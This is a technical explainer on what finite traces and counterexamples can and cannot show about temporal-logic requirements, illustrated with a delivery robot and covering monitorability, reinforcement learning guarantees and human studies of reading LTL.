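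A predictive monitor is designed to warn of violations earlier. Alamdari and colleagues sampled what an agent might do over its next three steps and counted how often those samples broke a rule. If the estimated risk was too high, the program had the agent choose again, reminded it of the rule, or took the next action from a more cautious model. In every environment, each model they tested broke fewer rules with at least one of these measures.

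A shield checks each proposed action before the controller carries it out and blocks any that could lead to a violation. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) applies the same idea to tool calls while the language model is still generating them. Its method rejects a call, for example, if the rules require the agent to log in first and the agent hasn't.

If the robot brakes because a predictive monitor intervened, the trace satisfies the slowing rule and contains no bad prefix. *Physical AI* points out that an alarm is not false just because the failure it warned of never happened. To show that the controller would have broken the rule, an engineer has to load the logged state and the same controller version into a simulator, switch off the intervention, and let the run continue.

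## What finite traces cannot settle about infinite behaviour

A monitor for G F dock always returns "inconclusive", because after any finite trace the delivery robot could still dock at every later step or never dock again. Amjad and colleagues give a second common example, G(request → F acknowledge). No finite trace decides this formula either, because any trace could continue with every request eventually acknowledged or with some request never acknowledged.

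### Which requirements a monitor can ever decide

An inconclusive verdict may be temporary. While the robot moves slowly towards its dock, slow U dock is undecided, but the next step may settle it. Bauer and colleagues call a finite trace ugly if neither it nor any finite extension gets a verdict of true or false. For G F dock, every finite trace is ugly. They call a property monitorable if it has no ugly prefixes, so that a verdict always remains possible.

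Other researchers define "monitorable" more loosely or more strictly. Amjad and colleagues arranged these definitions in a hierarchy. The table illustrates the hierarchy with requirements for the robot. BLS stands for Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart.

| Class | What finite traces can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly monitorable | settle every infinite trace | X slow |
| Safety | refute every violating trace | G(near → X slow) |
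| Guarantee | confirm every satisfying trace | F dock |
| Obligation | whatever combinations of safety and guarantee properties allow | F dock ∨ G slow |
| BLS-monitorable | always still reach a verdict on some continuation | G(near → X slow) ∧ G F dock |
| Weakly monitorable | reach a verdict on at least one trace | X slow ∨ G F dock |
| Not monitorable | nothing | G F dock |

The strongly monitorable properties are exactly those that are both safety and guarantee properties. The classes widen from this one to the weakly monitorable properties, each containing those before it, except that neither safety nor guarantee contains the other.

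A monitor cannot always detect violations of a monitorable property. F dock is a liveness property and has no bad prefixes, but it counts as monitorable because docking once confirms it. The robot's two requirements taken together are also monitorable, but an engineer who knows this has learned nothing about the docking half. Any finite trace can be extended to a verdict of false by adding a step where a person is near and then a step where the robot is fast, so no prefix is ugly. But a robot that obeys the slowing rule and never docks again will get "inconclusive" forever.

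Combining weakly monitorable requirements can also produce one that is not weakly monitorable. The requirements X slow ∨ G F dock and X ¬slow ∨ G F dock can each reach a verdict at the second step, but their conjunction is equivalent to G F dock, which never reaches one. Combining BLS-monitorable requirements with "and", "or" and "not" always gives a BLS-monitorable requirement, but only if there are finitely many of them. "The robot docks at least once", "at least twice" and so on are each monitorable, since enough visits confirm them. Together they require the robot to dock infinitely often, which is not monitorable.

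A property can have a finite counterexample only if it has at least one bad prefix, which means it is not a liveness property. In *On Relative and Probabilistic Finite Counterability*, Orna Kupferman and Gal Vardi call properties with a bad prefix counterable. They proved that deciding whether an LTL formula is a liveness property is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory needed can grow exponentially with the formula's length. An earlier paper had put the problem in PSPACE, where polynomial memory is enough, but its proof did not convince others and the question stayed open for years. Deciding whether a formula is a safety property is only PSPACE-complete.

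The proof encodes a tiling puzzle on a grid 2^n tiles wide. A bad prefix encodes a solution, and requiring every continuation to violate the formula checks all the columns. The same construction shows how long a finite counterexample may have to be. For a safety formula, the shortest bad prefix is at most exponential in the length of the formula. For a formula that is merely counterable, it can be doubly exponential, so a finite counterexample may exist but be far too long to write down.

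### Why a loop says more than a long log

Unlike a long log, a lasso can refute G F dock, because it shows that the system can repeat a loop forever. If the state at step 9 is the same as the state at step 5, and what can happen next depends only on the state, then the system can repeat the moves from step 5 to step 9 starting at step 9, then at step 13, and so on. A system with n states must repeat one within n + 1 steps, so such loops are easy to find in a finite model.

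On a physical robot, the hard part is showing that the state has repeated. Suppose the software sends the robot home after it has waited beside a person for 600 steps. In a log of 500 steps, the labels, camera image and chosen action may be identical at every step, but the waiting counter differs each time, and the robot will leave at step 600. A recurrent network, which carries an internal memory from one step to the next, can have such a counter hidden in numbers that nobody designed. The state also includes the battery charge, the patience of the person in the corridor and, if the robot keeps learning while it works, the network's weights.

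Nearly equal states don't prove a loop either. The robot might balance at a point where it neither approaches the person nor retreats, but where any deviation grows by 1 percent per step. If it starts 1 millimetre off, a sensor that rounds to the nearest centimetre gives the same reading for about 160 steps, so the robot appears to be in a loop while it is drifting away. After about 700 steps, it is a metre from the balance point.

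For real-valued states, an engineer can replace the repeated state with a set of states. If the set contains no state at the dock and the closed loop can never leave it, every run that enters the set violates G F dock. Reachability analysis can sometimes prove this, but the evidence is then a proof about a model, and it holds only for disturbances within the model's bounds.

A deterministic simulator is an intermediate case because it stores every number with finite precision. If all its stored values, including the state of any random number generator, exactly match those from an earlier step, the simulated run will loop forever. But rounding may have created the loop, so this conclusion applies only to the simulator.

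### Asking for a deadline instead

The most common workaround is to add a time bound to the requirement. "Always dock within 3 steps", written G(dock ∨ X dock ∨ XX dock ∨ XXX dock), is a safety property, and any finite trace containing four steps in a row without dock is a bad prefix.

The robot can slow down for a person for exactly one step and still meet this deadline. In the run s0 s1 s2 s3 s0, it meets a person, slows down, and gets home just in time. If the person stays one step longer, the run begins s0 s1 s2 s3 s3 and the robot misses the deadline. It may still go home at the next step and dock infinitely often after that, so this counterexample to the deadline does not refute G F dock.

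A robot that always docks within 3 steps also docks infinitely often, so proving that it meets the deadline also proves G F dock. However, no fixed deadline is equivalent to G F dock, because a robot that stays away for one step, then two, then three, and so on, satisfies G F dock and still eventually misses any fixed deadline.

Time limits have the same effect in logics that measure time in seconds. Amara, Foughali and colleagues (2026) contrast "every request is eventually followed by a grant" with "every request is followed by a grant within 5 time units" in *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics*. They call a formula violation-monitorable if some monitor catches every violation and never raises a false alarm. For metric temporal logic, which attaches time intervals to "until", they prove that a formula is violation-monitorable if every "until" without a time limit lies under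 an odd number of negations. If the number is always even, a monitor can confirm every satisfying run.

G F dock can be written with "until" (U) as ¬(true U ¬(true U dock)). The outer U is under one negation and the inner U is under two, so neither half of the rule applies. If the inner U has a limit of 5, the rule applies only to the outer one, and the formula becomes violation-monitorable. Nesting depth makes no difference. The result assumes that time keeps advancing, because otherwise infinitely many events could occur before the limit passes.

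A deadline needs a reason, and that reason often shows that the deadline was the real requirement. If the robot has to dock because its battery lasts eight hours, G F dock was too weak, because a robot that docks once a year satisfies it. If no such reason exists, a violation mainly reflects which deadline someone chose.

### Reading the formula on a finite trace

Finite-trace LTL gives the same formula a different meaning. G F dock then requires only that the robot be at its dock at the last step.

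On infinite traces, F G dock means that the robot eventually docks and never leaves, while G F dock means only that it is docked infinitely often. On a finite trace, F G dock requires some step from which dock stays true until the end, and the last step is enough. Both formulas therefore hold exactly when dock is true at the last step, so a finite log cannot distinguish them.

The verdict also depends on when recording stops. For the run s0 s1 s0 s1, it is true after the first step, then false, then true, then false. Bauer and colleagues built this behaviour into a four-valued logic, RV-LTL. Where LTL3 returns "inconclusive", RV-LTL returns "presumably true" or "presumably false", depending on whether the formula evaluates to true or false on the trace so far. Amjad and colleagues point out that these presumptive verdicts are not guaranteed to be sound.

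Finite-trace LTL is the right choice for a task that ends. For example, a log of a complete shift can refute the requirement "At the end of the shift, the robot is at its dock." If the log was cut off at noon, the same verdict is very weak evidence of a violation, because the robot could still have returned to its dock before the shift ended.

### Prefixes that are bad for one system

Every continuation of a bad prefix must violate the property, including continuations that the system could never produce. Kupferman and Gal Vardi relax this by calling a finite run bad relative to a system if every continuation that the system can produce violates the property. Their example is a system that must answer every request, but some sequence of inputs leads it into an error state in which it stops answering. The requirement is not a safety property, but the run up to the error state is bad relative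 to this system. They argue that returning this run, marked as bad relative to the system, helps the user more than returning a lasso.

The robot's four-state table contains no such run for G F dock, because the robot can reach its dock from every state. Suppose its motor can fail while it waits beside a person. We add a state s4 in which only slow is true and whose only next state is s4 itself. The run s0 s1 s2 s3 s4 is bad relative to the new table. It is stronger evidence than the lasso in which the robot waits in s3 forever, because the robot in s4 cannot reach its dock even if people eventually walk away.

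The verdict depends on the table being complete. It is wrong if a technician can restart the motor but the table omits that move. Kupferman and Gal Vardi also assume that different states have different labels, so that the trace reveals which state the system is in. If s4 had the same labels as s3, the trace would not show whether the robot was stuck or yielding.

Bollig gives an example of partial observation in which the property is F error, but errors are invisible. The system eventually enters either a recovery mode, which it uses only after an error, or a success mode, in which errors never occur. Seeing the success mode refutes F error, even though F error is a liveness property and has no bad prefix in the ordinary sense.

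Deciding whether a relative bad prefix exists and finding a shortest one is still EXPSPACE-complete for LTL, and the prefix can again be doubly exponential in the formula's length. But the running time grows only linearly with the size of the system, which in practice is larger than the formula. If the formula behaves as a safety property on this system, the complexity drops to PSPACE.

### Prefixes that almost surely end in a violation

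A lasso may be possible and still have probability zero. For example, if the robot has a one in ten chance of leaving a person's side at each step, the run in which it waits there forever has probability zero. Kupferman and Gal Vardi's second relaxation allows for such runs by defining a finite run as bad in the probabilistic sense if a random continuation satisfies the property with probability zero.

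In their example, a system must eventually stop allocating memory, but some inputs lead it to a state in which it allocates memory after every request. The system would still meet the requirement if requests stopped forever, but this has probability zero when requests arrive at random. For the delivery robot, F G ¬near means "from some point on, the robot never meets anyone again". A run that alternates between s0 and s1 forever satisfies this formula. But if every move in the table has a positive probability, the robot visits all four states infinitely often with probability one, so the single state s0 is already a bad prefix in this sense.

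By contrast, the robot satisfies G F dock under the probabilistic view, because it docks infinitely often with probability one. Both lassos for this property therefore describe runs that almost surely never happen. With the broken-motor state added, almost every run that violates G F dock does so by entering s4, and the prefix ending at that step is enough to recognise the violation. This is an instance of a general theorem in the paper that, for any LTL property and any finite system, the violating runs without such a prefix have total probability zero, so every LTL property behaves like a safety property in this respect.

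In a finite system, whether a continuation has probability zero depends only on which moves are possible, so the exact probabilities aren't needed. Deciding whether a system has such a prefix is a PSPACE problem, rather than EXPSPACE as in the non-probabilistic case, and the prefixes can be exponentially shorter. A user can also accept less certainty to get a shorter prefix, by asking for the shortest one after which the chance of satisfying the formula falls below a chosen value.

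In return, the engineer has to assume that the choices are random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. A trained network that always picks the same action in the same situation does not choose randomly at s3. It may leave in nine situations out of ten and stay forever in the tenth, and a table that lists a probability of "one in ten" would hide this. A person who blocks the robot on purpose doesn't behave randomly either. In systems with infinitely many states, the exact probabilities can also matter. For example, a robot that drifts away from its dock along an endless corridor may never come back, even though a step towards the dock is always possible.

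### Refuting and confirming a safety rule

One finite trace can refute the claim that the robot always obeys the slowing rule, but no number of traces without a violation can confirm it.

Confirming that the robot never breaks the rule requires covering all runs, either through a model checker's exhaustive search or through an inductive invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every possible move preserves. "The robot has not broken the rule yet" is too weak to be an inductive invariant. It allows a situation that never actually arises, in which the rule's automaton is on alert while the robot is at its dock. The robot's next move from there, driving off fast, would break the rule.

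For the repaired robot, which always brakes, a stronger statement works: "the rule is unbroken, and the automaton is on alert exactly when the robot is in s2 or s3". It is true at the start. From s2 and s3, every move leads to a state in which the robot is slow, so the rule stays unbroken. In s0 and s1, the automaton is not on alert, so no move can break the rule. A reader can check this argument in a minute, and it covers runs of any length. Like the lasso, it depends on the table being correct.

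### What a learner can guarantee after finite practice

Training is also a finite sample of behaviour, so the same limit applies to learning. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) asked for which formulas a learning algorithm can guarantee a good policy after limited training in an unknown environment. They used the probably approximately correct (PAC) standard, in which the user chooses ε and δ and, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy must satisfy the formula with a probability within ε of the best possible. The number of samples may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

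They proved that a formula allows this if and only if it is finitary, meaning that some fixed number of steps always decides it. Finitary formulas are those that are both safety and guarantee properties, so they make up the strongly monitorable class at the top of the table.

The core of the proof is a pair of environments in which the learner starts in a waiting state with two actions. In one environment, the first action leads to the goal with a small probability p and the second leads to a trap with probability p. Otherwise the learner keeps waiting. In the other environment, the two actions are swapped. Until the learner sees a transition to the goal or the trap, it can only guess which environment it is in. To reach the goal with the required confidence 1 − δ, it needs at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p) samples. For δ = 0.1, that is about 160 samples if p is one in a hundred and about 1.6 million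 if p is one in a million. Since the learner doesn't know p, no fixed number of samples is enough.

The extension to every other formula relies on finding a lasso that the system can leave after any number of loops, where leaving reverses the verdict. For G F dock, the robot can stay at its dock for any length of time and then leave for good. Staying forever would satisfy the formula, but leaving for good violates it. The waiting state corresponds to the loop, and the rare move corresponds to leaving it.

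The slowing rule also fails the test. A single run can refute it, but guaranteeing that bad runs are rare requires knowledge of moves that the learner may never have seen. As the theorem predicts, existing algorithms in Yang and colleagues' experiments needed far more samples when p fell from 0.1 to 0.001.

The theorem concerns guarantees that hold in all environments, and most responses to it drop that requirement. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, give the learner one extra number, the ε-recurrence time. For a fixed policy, this is the number of steps after which, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run has entered a group of states that it will never leave and has visited each of them twice. Given this number, their algorithm needs only polynomially many samples.

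The recurrence time also determines how long a log must be to provide evidence about G F dock. For a system with fixed probabilities, Perez and colleagues sketch a simple estimate based on recording many runs of that length and counting those whose recurring states satisfy the requirement. With ε and δ both set to 0.05, 738 runs are enough to estimate the true probability to within 0.1 with 95 percent confidence.

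However, someone must supply the recurrence time. If only the smallest transition probability is known, the paper gives an upper bound on that time. For the robot's four states and a smallest probability of 0.1, the bound is about 295,000 steps, although with the probabilities used earlier the robot would usually need fewer than a hundred. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) argues that such parameters are typically unknown, and proves a different kind of guarantee for reaching a target: with probability one, the algorithm produces only optimal policies from some finite point on. By the theorem of Yang and colleagues, no general rule can determine in advance when that point will come.

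Yang and colleagues list other alternatives. One can use finitary objectives, such as deadlines with a fixed end, accept an algorithm that reports whatever ε it has reached (possibly 1, which guarantees nothing), or replace LTL with a similar logic that gives less weight to the distant future.

A second negative result concerns rewards. Reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward, so engineers translate the formula into an automaton and reward the learner according to the automaton's transitions. In *An Impossibility Result in Automata-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2022) proved that this cannot work in general for Rabin automata, a common type. A Rabin automaton accepts a run that visits certain good states infinitely often and the matching bad states only finitely often.

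Suppose a robot must eventually stay at the east dock forever or at the west dock forever. "Always go east" and "always go west" are both optimal policies. Under the usual ways of combining rewards, such as averages or discounted sums, a random mixture of two optimal policies is also optimal. But a robot that tosses a coin at every step keeps moving between the docks forever, which violates the requirement. A reward that depends only on the automaton's moves therefore can't distinguish this mixture from the policies that satisfy the requirement.

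The result assumes that the reward has no memory beyond the automaton and that mixtures of optimal policies stay optimal. It does not affect G F dock, because Hahn and colleagues also list translations that work for suitable Büchi automata and for parity automata, with parameters that may have to fit the environment. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) removes the first assumption. It proves that rewards with their own finite memory can preserve the optimal policies for every LTL formula, and that a learner can then find an optimal policy in the limit.

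## Whether people can check and understand a counterexample

Anyone who receives a counterexample has to check whether the system can really produce the run, whether the run violates the formula, and whether the formula expresses what the engineer meant. Software can do the first two checks without relying on the tool that found the run, but the third needs a person.

### Checking a trace without the tool that found it

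Finding a violating run may take hours of searching, but checking one takes a single pass through it. For the delivery robot's run s0 s1 s2 s2, a reader needs only the table of moves and the slowing rule, which R stands for here:

| Step | State | Does the table allow this? | True propositions | Remaining obligation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | s0 | yes, the robot starts here | dock, slow | R |
| 1 | s1 | yes, s0 leads to s1 | none | R |
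| 2 | s2 | yes, s1 leads to s2 | near | slow at the next step, and R |
| 3 | s2 | yes, s2 leads to s2 | near | impossible to meet, because slow is false |

The third column shows that the model allows the run, and the last column shows that the run breaks the rule. For a trained policy, the engineer replaces the third column with a replay. At every step, the same version of the network must choose the logged action, and the simulator must reach the logged state. A run that passes the replay isn't spurious for that simulator.

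A program for the last column can be very short. For the slowing rule, it looks for a step with near followed by a step without slow. For an arbitrary LTL formula, it works out the truth of each part of the formula at every position, starting with the smallest parts. This also works for a lasso. For s0 s1 s2 (s3 forever) and the docking requirement, the result is:

| Position | State | dock | F dock | G F dock |
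|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | s0 | true | true | false |
| 1 | s1 | false | false | false |
| 2 | s2 | false | false | false |
| 3, repeated forever | s3 | false | false | false |

The robot never returns to its dock, so F dock is false from position 1 on, and G F dock is therefore false at every position. The work of checking a formula grows only with its length times the number of positions.

The evaluator should share no code with the search tool, so that one bug can't affect both. But the two programs must agree on what a formula means. If a log ends while a person is near, the slowing rule is violated under finite-trace LTL but still undecided under the infinite-trace reading. A counterexample should therefore come with both the formula and the convention for interpreting it.

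### Marking what caused the failure

A correct trace may still be too large to read. In *Visual Analysis of Hyperproperties for Understanding Model Checking Results* (2021), six model-checking experts had to explain a counterexample with 29 steps and 50 propositions, or 1,450 truth values. Searching for a shorter counterexample reduces the number of steps, but most of the remaining values may still be irrelevant. Debbi (2018), in *Counterexamples in Model Checking*, concludes that engineers also need help analysing the trace. Some methods analyse the counterexample alone, and others compare it with successful runs.

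In *Explaining Counterexamples Using Causality* (2009), Beer, Ben-David and colleagues describe a method that uses only the counterexample and marks the truth values that caused the formula's first failure. The basic test is to change one value and see whether the violation disappears.

The robot's violating run has twelve truth values, three at each of four steps. Changing near to false at step 2 removes the violation, because the robot then doesn't have to be slow at step 3. Changing slow to true at step 3 also removes it. Changing any one of the other ten values leaves the violation in place, so the method marks only these two as causes. The person is still near at step 3, but that value isn't a cause because it only affects whether the robot must be slow at step 4.

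This test fails if two things went wrong at once. Suppose the robot must both slow down and beep after meeting a person, and it does neither. Correcting either omission alone doesn't remove the violation, so the test identifies neither as a cause. Beer and colleagues instead use a definition of causality by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. Under this definition, a value is a cause if changing it removes the violation, possibly after other changes that leave the violation in place. If we first make the robot beep, the rule is still violated, and making the robot slow down then removes the violation. The failure to slow down is therefore a cause, and by the same argument so is the missing beep. Exact causes can be hard to compute, so the researchers used a fast approximation. IBM's verification tool RuleBase PE displayed the causes as red dots on the trace.

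The red dots show why the formula is false, but an engineer who wants to repair the robot needs to know where its behaviour first differed from a good run. The run s0 s1 s2 s3 obeys the rule and matches the violating run until the last move, so comparing the two points the engineer to the controller's decision in s2.

An explanation can also take the form of a proof, as in the monitors of Francalanza and Cini. For the robot's violation, the proof has three lines:

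- R fails because "near → X slow" fails at step 2.
- "near → X slow" fails at step 2 because near is true there and X slow is false.
- X slow is false at step 2 because slow is false at step 3.

Lima, Herasimau and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Online Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic*, built a monitor that returns such proofs for rules with time limits. Their proof system can derive every correct verdict, unlike that of Francalanza and Cini. Users can explore a proof interactively, and a separate program, which the researchers verified in Isabelle, can check it. Proofs about deadlines can get long. A proof that the robot failed to dock within 3 steps has to cite all four steps without dock, and a deadline of 1,000 steps would require citing 1,001.

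Engineers may prefer an explanation in the terms of their own design. In *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2023), Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues tested such an explanation at Bosch. Their tool takes a model checker's counterexample, names the components and requirements that conflict, and highlights the states and variables involved. Thirteen engineers who knew formal methods worked with the raw output and then with the explanation, and most said the explanation was quicker and easier to understand. The study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

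The same researchers surveyed 41 Bosch engineers, and 23 said that making formal notation easier to understand would definitely increase the use of formal methods. One expert disagreed, arguing that anyone who can do the hard work of specifying a system can also handle the notation.

### How well people read temporal logic

Researchers often describe temporal logic as easy for people to interpret. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim about formal specifications, and none had tested the claim on people other than their own authors.

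They then ran their own experiment with 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each participant saw 30 games of capture the flag on a grid, each with a signal temporal logic formula that restricted the blue team's plans. Participants had to decide whether the formula was valid, meaning that every plan it allowed would win. If not, they had to say whether it allowed a losing plan or no plan at all. On average, they got 45 percent right. Half of the formulas in the pool were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have got about 50 percent.

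Participants tended to answer "valid", and they were wrong more often than right when a formula allowed the blue team to lose. Translating the formula into English or drawing it as a decision tree didn't significantly improve accuracy, although participants preferred the English version. Familiarity with formal methods helped somewhat, but people who had it were just as confident when they were wrong.

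Siu and colleagues suspect that participants looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. A counterexample shows the reader the losing plan they would have missed. Reading a counterexample is also easier than the participants' task, because the reader follows a single run instead of considering every run that a formula allows.

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied this easier task along with translation between LTL and English. The project began after a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL in a talk and nobody noticed, though some of the audience knew LTL. After a first round to develop the questions, they tested 57 students, 29 researchers who had used LTL before, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. When describing a formula in English, the first student group got 23 percent of answers wrong and the researchers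 got 15 percent wrong. When writing a formula from an English sentence, the same groups got 47 and 28 percent wrong. The second student group did about as badly as the first.

In the questions about whether a trace satisfies a formula, the most common mistake was to think that φ U ψ can be true even if ψ never happens. Someone who believes this would reject a correct counterexample to slow U dock in which the robot stays slow forever and never docks. Every counterexample is a violating trace, and when Siu and colleagues reanalysed the answers, they found signs that people had more trouble recognising violating traces than satisfying ones.

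In a later study, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues added a task close to reading a counterexample, which asks why a given formula rejects a given trace. The table shows the share of wrong answers. The groups answered different sets of questions, so small differences between columns mean little.

| Task | Trained students, 2023 | Trained students, 2024 | Researchers | Novices before a lecture | Novices after it |
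|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a trace satisfies a formula | 2% | 3% | 8% | 27% | 20% |
| Explain why a formula rejects a trace | 20% | 4% | 22% | – | – |
| Describe a formula in English | 16% | 16% | 20% | 48% | 39% |
| Write a formula | 21% | 25% | 34% | 66% | 63% |

The researchers came from a symposium on finite-trace logics, and many had to answer in 15 minutes between talks. The high error rates for explaining a rejection are probably misleading, because the 2023 question was multiple choice and sometimes two of the choices could reasonably apply. When the 2024 students could answer in their own words, only 4 percent of answers were wrong.

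Every group found judging a trace much easier than writing a formula, which suggests that short traces are a good way to check whether a formula matches what somebody meant. The traces in these tests had only a few states and three propositions, so the results don't show that people can judge a trace with 29 steps and 50 propositions.

### When the formula is wrong

Suppose an engineer forgets the X in the slowing rule and writes G(near → slow). In the run s0 s1 s2 s3 s0, the robot meets a person, brakes and goes home. This run violates the formula because the robot isn't yet slow in s2. Replay confirms that the run is real, and the evaluator confirms the violation. The counterexample is valid, but it violates a requirement nobody intended, so the engineer may try to repair a robot that works.

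A formula that is too weak is worse because it produces no trace for anyone to question. In the study with the table above, 14 people translated "red is on exactly once" as F(red ∧ X G ¬red). This formula requires red to go off for good at some point, but lets it come on any number of times before that. If an engineer made the same mistake with "the robot docks exactly once", a search for violations would miss every run in which the robot docks twice and then never again.

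Language models also make such mistakes. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) includes a formula that a language model generated for "the red light is on in exactly one state, not necessarily the first". The formula, red ∧ F G ¬red, requires the light to be on in the first state and also lets it stay on for more than one state.

*Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) presents PICK, a tool for catching these errors. PICK obtains several candidate formulas, for example from a language model. It computes traces that some candidates accept and others reject, and asks the user whether each trace fits what they meant. For the two versions of the slowing rule, s0 s1 s2 s3 s0 is such a trace. If the engineer accepts it, this counts against the version without X. PICK eliminates a candidate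 after two such disagreements. If it eliminates all of them, either no candidate was right or the user's answers were inconsistent, and the user has to revise the description.

In the LTL test, people with essentially no knowledge of LTL judged traces without having to read a formula, and did about as well as people with training. According to the talk by Prasad and colleagues, the median was 8 judgements for a problem with three candidates and 13 for one with nine. The candidates came from people's answers in the earlier studies, so they included realistic mistakes.

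The PICK team ran a more direct comparison using regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. On a problem about words made of the letters a and b, 22 percent of people who chose directly from a list of candidates got it right, compared with 60 percent of those who judged examples while seeing the list and 72 percent of those who did so without it. On a problem about variable names, the figures were 50, 58 and 58 percent, and the differences were not significant.

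*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a more thorough way to find a trace on which two finite-trace formulas disagree. Its procedure first tries all short traces and can skip those that the environment rules out. If none works, it builds an automaton that accepts exactly the traces on which the formulas disagree. If this automaton accepts nothing, the formulas are equivalent. One answer from the user eliminates one of the two formulas. This is efficient, but one wrong answer can eliminate the correct formula. The PICK team also started by eliminating candidates after one disagreement with the user. In their pilot tests with regular expressions, many users eliminated every candidate, and this became less common when the tool waited for a second disagreement.

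### What the trace leaves out

A counterexample can be false even when the formula is right, because the labels may be wrong. Suppose the monitor's own person detector wrongly reports a person at one step in 10,000. Over a million steps of fast driving through an empty corridor, this produces about 100 false violations. If the robot really breaks the rule five times in the same period, about 95 percent of the recorded counterexamples are false. The evaluator would confirm all of them, because it reads the same labels. A person has to check the camera images for the few values that the causality method marks, which is much less work than checking every label in the log.

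If the controller and the monitor share one detector and it misses a person, the log contains no counterexample, even if the robot hits that person.

The trace also doesn't explain why the network failed to brake. It records the observation and the action, but the reason lies in the network's weights, which the trace doesn't record. An engineer can test a possible cause by loading the state at step 2, changing one thing, such as the person's distance or the colour of their coat, and running the network again. If the network brakes for a red coat but not for a grey one, the colour matters in this situation. Finding out whether it matters elsewhere takes many more tests.

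A trace also doesn't show how many faults there are. The runs s0 s1 s2 s2 and s0 s1 s0 s1 s2 s2 both fail because of the same fault, the move from s2 to itself. A single requirement can also fail for unrelated reasons. *Controlling the Generation of Multiple Counterexamples in LTL Model Checking* (Kromodimoeljo, 2014) gives the example of a cash machine that doesn't pay out 500 dollars. The account may be short of money, the keypad may have garbled the PIN, or the customer may have reached the daily limit.

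Most model checkers at the time stopped at the first counterexample, and the few that continued often returned many slight variations of it. Engineers could exclude a known failure by changing the formula or the model and searching again, but this was slow and prone to error. Kromodimoeljo's method lets them direct the search by giving a condition that every state in the run must meet or one that at least one state in the loop must meet. If an engineer requires the robot to be slow somewhere in the loop, the search for a docking violation must return a lasso that ends in s3, where the robot waits beside the person, rather than the one in which the robot never brakes.

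Some failures don't appear as a violating run. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, describes such cases for TLA+, a specification language he teaches. One of the limits he lists is specific to TLA+, which can't directly state a property that spans two or more steps, while LTL can by nesting the "next" operator X. Others also apply to LTL, because an LTL property must be true or false of each run separately.

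One run is not always enough to show that a robot violates a requirement. "The robot can always get back to its dock" is a claim about which runs are possible. A run in which the robot stays away doesn't refute it, because the robot might have been able to return. "The robot brakes as early for a person in a wheelchair as for a person on foot" compares runs, so a counterexample needs two runs that are identical except for the wheelchair. Wayne calls this kind of requirement a hyperproperty. Hyperproperties include many security requirements and all statistical ones, such as a limit on the 95th percentile of braking times. Engineers can sometimes check a hyperproperty by modelling two copies of the system side by side, so that one run of the combined model contains both runs.

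Such workarounds don't help when nobody can state the requirement as a formula. The people in the corridor may want a robot that doesn't frighten them, and the slowing rule captures only part of that. A robot that slowly followed someone half a metre behind would obey the rule at every step, so a search for violations would find none.
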